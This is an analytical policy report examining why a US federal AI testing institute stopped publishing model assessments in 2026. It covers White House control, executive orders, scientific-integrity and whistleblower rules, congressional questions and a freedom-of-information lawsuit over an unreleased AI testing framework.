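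Even staff who kept their jobs would have had good reason to avoid starting long projects, because they did not know who would lead them, whether the institute would survive or what it would be for. That uncertainty eased after the June renaming and the July Action Plan, and NIST then advertised for experts, including through federal hiring, in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The timing fits this explanation well, since the institute published its first Trump-era assessment two months after the plan and seven months after the threatened cuts.

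Staff losses are a weaker explanation for why reports on American models stopped. A staff shortage should have reduced testing as well as publication, but the institute kept testing unreleased models and completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST has not published a count by year, so most of those tests could in principle date from 2024. The institute also published three assessments of Chinese models and at least seven other texts.

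Both explanations could be true. A small team with more tests than it can write up will first finish the reports its superiors have asked for, and the Action Plan called for reports on Chinese models. Reports on American models could therefore have stopped without anyone forbidding them. The institute's dated work plans or abandoned drafts of assessments would show whether that happened.

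## Why did the institute stop publishing its model assessments in June 2026?

White House officials told the institute to stop, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The halt was to last while the administration carried out an executive order on advanced AI that Trump had signed the week before. Neither that order nor the national security memorandum Trump issued three days later mentions a halt, and the White House has not explained one on the record. The best-supported explanation is a dispute over which office should judge AI models, but much of the evidence comes from officials who seem to have been on one side of it.

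### The instruction and its scope

The Journal's article, available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross. He is the National Cyber Director and runs a White House cybersecurity office. People familiar with the matter said that he and others had told the institute to halt its public assessments, but that it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Later that summer, two people familiar with the institute's role told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing.

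The Journal does not give the number of its sources or their offices, and it describes no written instruction. Its reporter first wrote that officials had "asked" the institute to stop, and then that they had "told" it to. The difference matters because Cairncross is outside NIST's chain of command, so Lutnick could in principle have refused a request from him. The article does not report whether anyone consulted Lutnick.

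The publication dates of the institute's assessments show no sign of a halt. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July, 77 days after its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out 140 days after the one of Kimi K2 Thinking. The institute and the British institute also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July.

These dates would fit the Journal's account if officials exempted Chinese models from the halt because the AI Action Plan called for reports on them. Officials may instead have approved the July texts one by one, or lifted the halt and reimposed it. The exemption fits best, since all the known assessments after the halt covered Chinese models. A halt with that exemption would have made little visible difference, because the institute had published nothing on a named American model since December 2024. It would have stopped only reports that staff were planning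 or drafting, and no published account describes any.

In November, ABC News carried AP's report that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because NIST has posted the institute's practices for handling incidents under its third name, which dates from late September. AP probably meant model assessments. AP also reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

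The halt is the closest thing to political clearance in the institute's record. According to the Journal, White House officials stopped the institute from publishing all model assessments without checking any of them for errors or dangerous details. But no source describes an official reading a finished assessment and refusing to release it, so it is unclear whether the halt led to any withheld publications.

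### What the order and the memorandum provide

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to set up a new system for testing models. They had to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber abilities, decide the level at which it would become a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers.

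Suppose a company is about to finish a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the framework, it could ask the government whether the model is covered. The NSA Director would decide after consulting Cairncross, CISA, the president's science adviser and officials elsewhere in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). If the model was covered, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The company could also help officials choose those partners, which might include power grid or hospital operators. It could decline to take part, because the order rules out mandatory licences or approvals.

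The order does not mention the institute. It requires the agencies designing the system to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the NIST Director, but does not list Commerce among those the NSA Director consults about a particular model. A draft from May had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the lobbying firm BGR.

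The order's only provision on publicity is that officials share the classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The government's access to covered models is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Those terms could stop the institute from writing about an unreleased American model that it received under the framework. They would not obviously apply to a Chinese model that anyone can download, or to an American model already on sale. The testing provisions concern only cyber abilities, but the institute also works on biological and chemical risks. Officials could therefore have carried out the order without halting every assessment.

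The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the Office of the Federal Register dates to 5 June, covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. It gives other agencies tasks that resemble the institute's. The Department of War, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA must develop partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. The Director of National Intelligence must also prioritise analysing foreign AI.

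The memorandum is more explicit about publication. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. They had to send these to Cairncross and the president's science adviser "for review prior to publication, where appropriate". A separate strategy on AI risk, including basic security practices, had to go to those two officials, as well as the budget director and the national security adviser, before publication. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

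The provision does not specify the grounds on which the reviewers may object, so it allows political clearance as well as a hazard review. It does not cover the institute's texts, but the same two officials later reportedly gained influence over the institute.

### Two directors, a deleted page and an unreleased framework

The halt came in the middle of several other changes. Some are on the public record, and others depend on unnamed officials.

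| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director, and Chris Fall replaces him | Press reports, with unnamed officials on the reason |
| About April | Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage the institute | Unnamed Commerce official |
| 5 May | Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Public announcement |
| By 11 May | The announcement disappears from the Commerce Department's website | Reuters check of the site |
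| 21 May | Trump postpones signing an earlier version of the order | Trump's own remarks |
| 2 and 5 June | Trump issues the order and the memorandum | Official texts |
| The following week | The Journal reports the halt | Unnamed sources |
| July | Assessments of two Chinese models appear | Published texts |
| About July | Fall resigns, and Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Commerce Department |
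| August | The administration finalises the testing framework but does not release it | CBS News |
| 12 October | Report that three officials will move to the White House | Unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | Report that staff were asked to report there informally | Two unnamed former officials |

Reports differ on how Burns left. AP wrote that he was "fired within days", while the Journal reported that the White House "abruptly asked him to resign". Tom's Hardware wrote in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that he was "pushed out". All three describe a departure Burns did not choose. A requested resignation would leave fewer records than a dismissal, because nobody has to state formal grounds for it in writing.

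Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Journal, "some officials" believed his removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. To take the job, Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares, which had been the most obvious conflict of interest.

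At about the same time, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, to manage the institute jointly with the Commerce Department, according to a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the claim. If it is accurate, Cairncross was acting as a manager brought in by the Commerce Secretary when he reportedly ordered the halt in June, though no public document sets out his powers. The Commerce official had a reason to present the arrangement as Lutnick's idea rather than as a loss of control.

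The deleted page announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the institute test their models before release. By the afternoon of 11 May the page showed only an error message, and the link later redirected to the institute's website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. A month later, the Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal.

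They linked it to the executive order that the administration was still drafting, which is plausible. Tom's Hardware noted that the agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The announcement therefore publicised voluntary testing by a Commerce agency before the president had decided who would test models or whether testing would be voluntary. No source reports that the agreements ended, and the text of the announcement survives.

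Timing less easily explains why the testing framework is unpublished. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not released it. The order did not require officials to publish it. The Journal's sources had tied the institute's halt to the order, and by August the agencies had finished the order's main task on model testing. If the order caused the halt, the institute should then have been free to publish again. Officials may regard the order as still in progress, or the framework itself may restrict what the institute can release. Outsiders cannot check because Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents in a records case, The Information reported.

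Fall resigned about three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation but gave no reason, according to Financial Express, and no published account links it to the halt. Distrust of his background is an unlikely reason, because the administration chose him after removing Burns and he had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He may have had reason to be frustrated, though that doesn't show why he left. Transformer reported that the institute was only marginally involved in the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do and his office seems to have tested it days earlier.

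Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the institute's acting director while continuing to run NIST. The head of NIST approves research papers for release, so Raman now decides whether to release work that the institute's director would normally argue for publishing.

### The move towards the White House

According to CNA, a move reported in October would put three senior institute officials in the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two sources who asked AP for anonymity to protect current staff described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office that AP did not name. The accounts may describe the same plan at different stages, or the administration may have dropped a formal transfer for a less visible arrangement.

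Under an informal arrangement, NIST's review and the Commerce Department's rules still apply to the institute's texts, but the people who would apply them may be taking direction from elsewhere. A scientist who thought an official had blocked a paper for political reasons could appeal within the Commerce Department, but the appeal might never reach the person who made the decision. Kratsios also seems unlikely to push for public assessments, since he called in 2025 for NIST to go "back to basics".

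Other changes have moved AI policy further from the Commerce Department. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, so none of the four comes from Commerce. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that appointing Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He argued in the longer version of AP's article that La Nación printed that officials should explain such decisions in public.

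AP also reported a more favourable view from people it did not name, who think working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some merit. In the dispute over Mythos, according to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, were among those competing for influence, while the institute's evaluations seem to have had little effect. Test results might count for more if the people who produced them worked alongside the people making the decision.

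The argument about money is weaker, because no source reports that the move has brought any new funds. More influence inside the government would also not restore the public reports. Good unpublished advice would help the president, but companies choosing a model and researchers checking a developer's claims would learn nothing from it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such roles.

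### Security, politics or rivalry?

The Journal presents the halt as a sign that the White House was tightening its control over AI as security concerns grew. It links the change to Anthropic's Mythos and other models that can carry out cyberattacks. The case for more secrecy is reasonable. Public scores showing which model is best at breaking into networks could help attackers choose one, and might help foreign intelligence services decide which company's model is most worth stealing. A classified benchmark would also be less useful if a civilian agency were publishing scores from similar tests.

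The July assessment of Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it reported cyber results after the halt, including the strongest American models' average progress through a simulated attack. A narrower security rule that kept only detailed findings on American models secret would fit better. The institute could have applied such a rule one text at a time, much as it gave its 2024 biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in general terms. The Journal does not report any of its sources saying that a particular assessment was dangerous.

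**Hostility to Anthropic** is a good explanation for Burns's removal, though it comes from unnamed officials, but a poor one for the halt. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the decision "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reported. In June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models. But the halt applied to assessments in general and came when Fall was director. If the administration had wanted to damage Anthropic, it might have preferred to publish a report on how dangerous Mythos was.

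Some critics told AP they feared that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Companies did influence the executive order. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes this to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Trump said he did not want to put America's lead over China at risk, according to the AP report *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (Magnolia Tribune, 2026). The earlier version allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model, and the signed one allows 30. BGR reported that some industry officials had wanted 14.

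But at least one leading company, OpenAI, supported the institute. It discussed with officials the importance of preserving the institute's power, according to the Journal. In the week of the order, it also published a policy blueprint that called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the institute's testing and its relationships with developers.

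OpenAI had its own reasons to support the institute. Analysts told the Journal that the new process could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials judged a model risky and slowed it down. The institute can only advise, so a developer may well prefer it to the NSA. The Journal's account of OpenAI's lobbying does not mention public reports, and a company could want the institute to keep testing its models but be content for the results to stay private. That would not explain who ordered the halt, but it may help explain why the halt continued despite the industry's support for the institute.

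People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. They described the order as a win for him and Bessent, who had both wanted more emphasis on security. Other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

The official documents support part of this account. The order puts the NSA Director in charge of deciding which models are covered, and the memorandum gives the institute no role. The reported move in October would have put three of the institute's senior officials under Cairncross and Kratsios. The complaints about Cairncross's motives are weaker evidence, because they probably came from people who wanted the institute to keep its role. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the whole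 administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

The sides were also less clear than the Journal's account suggests. Bessent had pushed for more attention to security, but he and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access to its models, Transformer reported. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross in. An official could also have wanted the NSA to do this work for real security reasons, so the instruction could serve both security and Cairncross's influence.

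Two details suggest that the halt had more to do with controlling what the institute published than with the danger of publishing it. The Journal's sources described a halt to model assessments in general, not only to cyber results. If the halt was meant to last only until the new rules were ready, it should have ended when the administration finalised the framework in August, but AP reported in November that the institute was still not publishing.

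## Do existing laws and integrity rules prevent political withholding?

Existing laws and integrity rules make political withholding harder to defend, but they do not prevent it. A federal statute, a presidential order and several departmental rules favour the release of government research, and NIST's own rules forbid the suppression of findings for political purposes. None of these rules lets a scientist force publication. In August 2026 the Commerce Department also removed the ban on political interference from its department-wide policy. Anyone who wants to see a withheld publication usually has to obtain it through a whistleblower, Congress or the Freedom of Information Act.

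### What the rules forbid

Section 1009 of the America COMPETES Act of 2007 told the White House science office to write principles that would prevent the "intentional or unintentional suppression or distortion" of federal research findings. Each civilian agency that does research then had to adopt a policy on releasing its data and results. Congress passed the act, which is mainly about funding for science and science education, the year after James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, complained that press officials were restricting what he could say in public.

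Congress left enforcement to the director of the White House science office, set no penalty, and gave scientists no right to sue. A scientist's complaint about White House pressure would therefore go to a White House official. The current director, Michael Kratsios, reportedly gained influence over the institute in 2026.

Section 1009 also covers only research by "a scientist employed by a Federal civilian agency". The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so any model tests that move there from the institute will be outside the statute. The department's own rule, quoted in *Agency Publishing Policies*, a compilation by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), is to "maximize the free flow" of scientific information to the public, within applicable law. Section 1009 may not cover the unreleased report on the 2024 Arlington event either. Volunteers and a non-profit did much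 of the work, and the statute may apply only if NIST scientists did some of the research.

NIST's integrity order has the clearest ban on political withholding. The 2024 version requires NIST to ensure that findings "are not suppressed or altered for political purposes", and its clearance procedures must forbid censorship and "unreasonable delay". The order defines political interference to include acts by political officials and acts "motivated by political considerations". So if career managers held back the Arlington report because they feared the incoming administration, they could have broken NIST's rule even though this was not political clearance.

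The order is weaker on enforcement. NIST's scientific integrity officer assesses complaints, and the head of its laboratory programmes, who works under the Director, normally decides them. Complaints about the Director's office go to the Commerce Department's integrity officer or an outside body. Arvind Raman runs both NIST and the institute, so a complaint about the institute's management would probably go there too. The order covers people working "at or for NIST", so it seems unlikely to apply to Sean Cairncross, the White House official who reportedly ordered the June halt.

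### "Restoring Gold Standard Science"

Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, in May 2025. According to a Department of Commerce summary, its principles include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. Agencies must make "influential scientific information, including models and analyses, publicly available" unless the law restricts it. In federal usage, information is influential if the agency expects it to have a clear and substantial effect on public policy or private decisions. An assessment of a leading AI model would seem to qualify, but the agency decides whether it does.

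Each agency head appoints a "senior appointee" to handle alleged violations of the order, who can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that the word "independent" appears in neither the order nor the White House guidance on it. An appointee who wanted to delay an institute assessment could also use the order's own terms. For example, the institute relies partly on private benchmarks that outsiders cannot rerun, so the appointee could object that an assessment is not reproducible, which would sound like an ordinary question of quality. No published account describes this happening.

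The order immediately put each agency back under the integrity policy it had on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, until the agency wrote a new one. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's note *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* described this as restoring the policies of the first Trump administration. The Interior Department went back to a 2014 text, according to USGS's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*.

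Read literally, this suspended the 2024 version of NIST's order and revived the one before it. NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019) also treats "concealment, censorship, or suppression" of valid research as a violation, but only when NIST management or individual NIST scientists are responsible, and it names no penalty. It allows limits set by contracts signed before the research began, as well as restrictions to protect privacy, proprietary information and national security.

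Outsiders cannot tell which version of its integrity rules NIST applies today. On its integrity page, last updated in August 2025, NIST commits to research free from "political or social allegiances" that are not essential to science. The page's definition of scientific integrity no longer includes protection from inappropriate influence, which the 2024 order called a hallmark of scientific integrity. Staff may not know much more than outsiders. A survey described in NIST's annual integrity report (2024) found a need for updated rules and for training to make people aware of them.

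| Rule | Main protection for findings | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1009, America COMPETES Act (2007) | Agencies must have policies on releasing research | Director of the White House science office | None |
| NIST integrity order (2024 version) | No suppression for political purposes, no unreasonable delay | NIST's integrity officer and the head of its laboratory programmes | Administrative action, with no fixed scale |
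| Executive Order 14303 (2025) | Influential scientific information must be public unless the law restricts it | A senior appointee in each agency | Referral for staff discipline |
| Commerce integrity order (August 2026) | General duty of honesty, objectivity and transparency | Commerce's integrity officer | From a written warning to dismissal |

### The words Commerce removed

Commerce issued a department-wide integrity order on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It replaced the order's text on 19 August 2026 without announcing the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) compared the two versions.

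The 2025 version was meant to ensure that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". It banned attempts to shape or interfere in scientific work "against well-accepted scientific methods and theories or without scientific justification". It also called for independent review of methods and facilities where appropriate, and listed "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The 2026 version omits all of this and defines scientific integrity only as adherence to professional practice, ethical behaviour and "the principles of honesty, objectivity, and transparency".

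Commerce has not explained the deletion, and its spokespeople did not respond to NPR. The only written reason is in the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which cites the Gold Standard Science order and its guidance as authority. The department issued a separate new directive on Gold Standard Science the same day, according to its list of changes. The order explains why Commerce revised its policy in 2026 but not why it dropped this ban, because a policy can require reproducible research and also forbid officials to suppress it. In Zapler's Axios article *Trump escalates war on federal data* (2026), White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the administration's commitment to "timely, accurate, and relevant data", but he was answering a general charge about federal statistics.

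The suspicions NPR reported are about the census. Commerce dated its revision one day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. Robert Santos, who ran the bureau under Biden, commented as an outsider that it was "entirely possible" the department had changed the policy to match its own conduct. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the bureau, called the deletion "a major change that eliminates the guardrails" against political interference. Nobody quoted in the article connects the revision to AI research, and the halt to the institute's assessments came two months earlier.

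The August revision's deletion of the January 2025 ban may have changed less in practice than it seems. If the 2025 executive order had already returned Commerce to its older rules, the ban had been suspended on paper for 15 months. Those older rules were in a March 2012 Department of Commerce legal memorandum that promoted clear and accurate presentation of scientific information. The revision permanently removed a ban that might otherwise have been suspended only temporarily.

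The remaining rules could still be used against an official who withheld a paper, though less easily. The new order prohibits "violations of Scientific Integrity" and applies to political appointees. A complainant could argue that hiding a sound finding breaches transparency, but investigators would have to infer a ban that the old text stated outright. The order requires bureaus to correct false or mistaken information, but it does not give anyone the power to release a text that the department has withheld.

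The investigators are also close to the people they might investigate. The department's integrity officer reports to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee. If the Secretary names no officer, the Deputy Secretary does the job or delegates it. The officer chooses all five members of the committee that investigates a complaint and makes the final decision. Complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's Inspector General instead, which is a safeguard. Where a bureau has no procedure of its own, the time limits total up to 171 days: 14 to assess the complaint, 120 to investigate, 30 to report and 7 to decide. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the new arrangement leaves "lots of opportunities to put pressure on staff".

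### Does the change cover NIST?

The revised order defines the department as including all its bureaus and offices, with no exemption for research bodies, and NPR reported that it applies to every Commerce agency. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) names NIST as one of four bureaus whose mission is mainly to generate scientific information, so NIST is one of the agencies the policy most affects.

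It is less clear whether NIST can keep its own ban. Bureaus may have their own integrity policies as long as these "do not conflict with or supersede" the department's order. The order sets "minimum requirements", which suggests that a bureau may be stricter and that NIST could keep forbidding political suppression. But the department's integrity officer, who answers to the Deputy Secretary, has to keep bureau policies consistent with the order, and could treat a ban that Commerce deliberately deleted as inconsistent with it.

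The revised order also leaves the 2008 order on public communications in force, so officials still may not reject a research paper because of its implications for policy, budget or management. This is now the department's firmest rule protecting a NIST scientist's ordinary statistical paper. It protects a model assessment much less, because officials could classify the assessment as an official communication and then refuse it on policy grounds.

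### The Hurricane Dorian case

The best-documented test of a Commerce integrity rule took place at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service. On 1 September 2019 Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit several states, including Alabama, harder than expected. Within about 20 minutes, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, correctly posted that the state would see no impact from the storm. Five days later NOAA issued an unsigned statement that criticised the office for speaking "in absolute terms".

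After scientists complained, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit chartered by Congress, investigated for NOAA. It found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Kay Roberts, a senior communications official, had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly violated the agency's integrity policy. NOAA released the findings in June 2020. The Commerce Department's Inspector General found that the acting White House chief of staff had asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for a correction or an explanation, and that department staff had then led the drafting of the statement.

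The inquiry was thorough, and its findings embarrassed senior NOAA officials. But the agency announced no punishment for Jacobs or Roberts, and the recommendations dealt mainly with procedure. Jacobs stayed in charge until the end of Trump's first term. Trump later nominated him to lead NOAA again, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025.

The NOAA case was in some ways easier than those at NIST. Anyone could compare NOAA's statement with the published forecasts, but outsiders cannot make such a comparison with a withheld publication. The Weather Service office had also already told the public the truth, so the statement could damage the office's reputation but not hide its forecast. Even so, the inquiry took about nine months. Its findings named only two people at NOAA, because the agency's policy did not govern the officials at Commerce and the White House who had wanted the statement.

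NOAA's later rules are more specific than any that now apply across Commerce. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) defines interference to include impeding "the content or timely release" of findings, with an exception where a statute, executive order or presidential memorandum explicitly requires the restriction. Such a rule would make the June 2026 halt at the institute hard to justify, because neither of the two presidential documents from that month mentions a halt to assessments.

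### Whistleblower protection

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 defines censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. It prohibits retaliation against federal employees who disclose such an effort, even to a journalist.

The law protects an employee who discloses censorship only if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship involves or will cause a breach of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not protect disclosures to the press of classified information or information that a statute specifically bars from release.

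Suppose an appointee blocks a NIST paper which finds that a hiring program rejects older applicants, and the scientist gives the paper to a reporter. It would be hard for the scientist to show a danger to public safety, and one blocked paper may not amount to gross mismanagement. The simplest argument would be that the appointee broke a rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these cases, has treated some written agency policies as rules for this purpose. Before August 2026, the scientist could have cited Commerce's ban on suppression for political purposes, if it was still in force. Now the scientist would need to rely on NIST's own order, the 2008 communications order or a claim of abuse of authority. The deletion of Commerce's ban in August therefore weakened whistleblower protection as well as the integrity policy, although Congress had not changed the 2012 Act.

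Two bodies outside Commerce enforce the Act. The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints of retaliation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order an agency to reinstate the employee with back pay and can discipline managers who retaliate. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel and one of the board's members in early 2025, and the board had too few members to decide cases for several months that year. Both bodies can protect the scientist's job when they work well, but neither can publish the paper.

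For the Arlington report, the protection depends on who the whistleblower is:

- A current NIST employee could have given it to the press in 2025 with a good claim to protection. No published account suggests that anyone had classified the report, and NIST's 2024 order forbade political suppression when officials reportedly shelved it.
- A former employee, like one of WIRED's sources, no longer has a NIST job to lose, though a future application for federal work could suffer.
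- Staff of Humane Intelligence might have protection if the organisation held a federal contract or grant. The law for contractors covers disclosures to Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, and leaves out the press.
- The volunteer testers were not employees of anyone involved, so this law gives them nothing. Any nondisclosure terms they signed would matter more.

This may be why the participant and officials who spoke to WIRED did so anonymously.

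### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the institute's reports had stopped, according to the AP article printed in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. AP did not name the members or report an answer. In November, five months into the halt, AP asked the White House about the institute and received a general statement about the new Super Intelligence Force.

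A letter from an individual member of Congress has no legal force, so an agency can ignore it. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the chair's support, and Republicans chaired the committees of both houses throughout the period. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch can take years in court.

On paper, though, Congress has the strongest claim to a withheld publication. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to Congress, at least when a committee makes the request, and a 1912 federal law protects government employees' right to give Congress information. A committee could ask NIST for the Arlington manuscript and the messages about it, and a NIST employee could hand over a copy without waiting for a subpoena. The manuscript is probably short, old and unclassified, so refusing would be awkward.

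Congress is less able to oversee the tests that the security agencies now control. Hickok (2026) noted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes. She accepts that keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but she objects that the secrecy also covers how officials apply the benchmark.

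### Freedom-of-information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records that a federal agency holds. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies, and even then it must release any unprotected parts it can reasonably separate. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue. The government then normally produces a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, and a judge decides whether the reasons are good enough.

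A lawsuit is testing whether the law can force the release of the White House's testing framework for AI models, which officials completed in August 2026 but did not publish. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the organisation's own account, lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. The organisation complains that officials are deciding which companies can release products "with no oversight from Congress, the public, or tech experts" outside the executive branch. This is an advocate's description, and the June order made the framework voluntary.

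Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction and for the unclassified records by 30 September. A White House spokesperson replied that some tests could involve classified information and said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the arrangements.

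The reply came on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the letter and index. The Information also saw the letter and reported the refusal. The records consist of:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
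- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record on legal authority;
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. Its earliest messages about partners are dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving early access before they had finished the rules for it.

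The government relied on four exemptions. The table shows how it used each one in this case and gives an estimate of how well each would fit the Arlington report.

| Exemption | What it protects | Use in the Protect Democracy case | Fit with the Arlington report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | Framework, messages about partners | Poor, because members of the public did the testing |
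| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Framework, messages about partners, under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Weak, unless companies supplied threat data under that law |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Messages about partners | Partial, for details of the companies' safeguards |
| 5 | Internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications | Framework, draft order | Good for drafts and reviewers' comments, weaker for results |

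The classification claim looks relatively strong, because the letter stated that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and judges rarely overrule the executive on classification. Customer lists are ordinary business secrets, which supports withholding the partners' names. The claim that the framework is protected deliberation looks weaker. That exemption covers advice given before a decision, not final policies, and officials had reportedly completed the framework by 1 August. The court may never decide that question, though, if it accepts the classification.

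Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The case does not directly concern the institute's assessments, but it gives some indication of how the administration would treat a request for them. An unpublished assessment of an unreleased American model could involve company secrets and classified tests. For a Chinese model that anyone can download, the government would probably have to rely on the exemption for internal deliberation, because there is no American company to protect.

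### A request for the Arlington report

The Arlington report looks easier to obtain than the testing framework. NIST would first have to hold a copy, because the Freedom of Information Act covers an agency's own records, not a manuscript stored only on Humane Intelligence's computers. If NIST has one, its best argument for withholding it would be that the text is a draft. Courts often let agencies withhold drafts so that staff can write candidly and readers do not mistake an abandoned version for official policy.

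That argument is stronger for some pages than for others. Comments from a NIST reviewer are plainly deliberative, but a table showing which prompts defeated a company's filter is factual, and a judge could order NIST to release it separately. NIST could respond that choosing which results to include was itself a judgement, a claim courts have sometimes accepted. Exemption 4 might justify removing some technical details about the products, although Synthesia has published its own account and the other companies have had two years to fix the weaknesses.

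A request for the messages about the report would be harder to win but more useful, since the dispute is mainly about motive. There is a precedent at Commerce. The Independent's *White House moves to guard data after Trump census pressure* reported that a lawsuit by the Brennan Center for Justice produced emails in January 2022 about political pressure on the 2020 census. In one, from September 2020, the Census Bureau's deputy director told colleagues that the department's involvement in technical matters was "unprecedented". The emails had named authors and dates and were written at the time, so they are much better evidence than anonymous recollection. But they came out 16 months after that message, when a different president was in office and the officials who had applied the pressure were gone.

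WIRED described the Arlington report in August 2025, a little over nine months after the event, while the agencies were still silent. But journalists relied on anonymous sources, and the public learned only the total number of findings, 139, and a few examples.

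## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they have worked?

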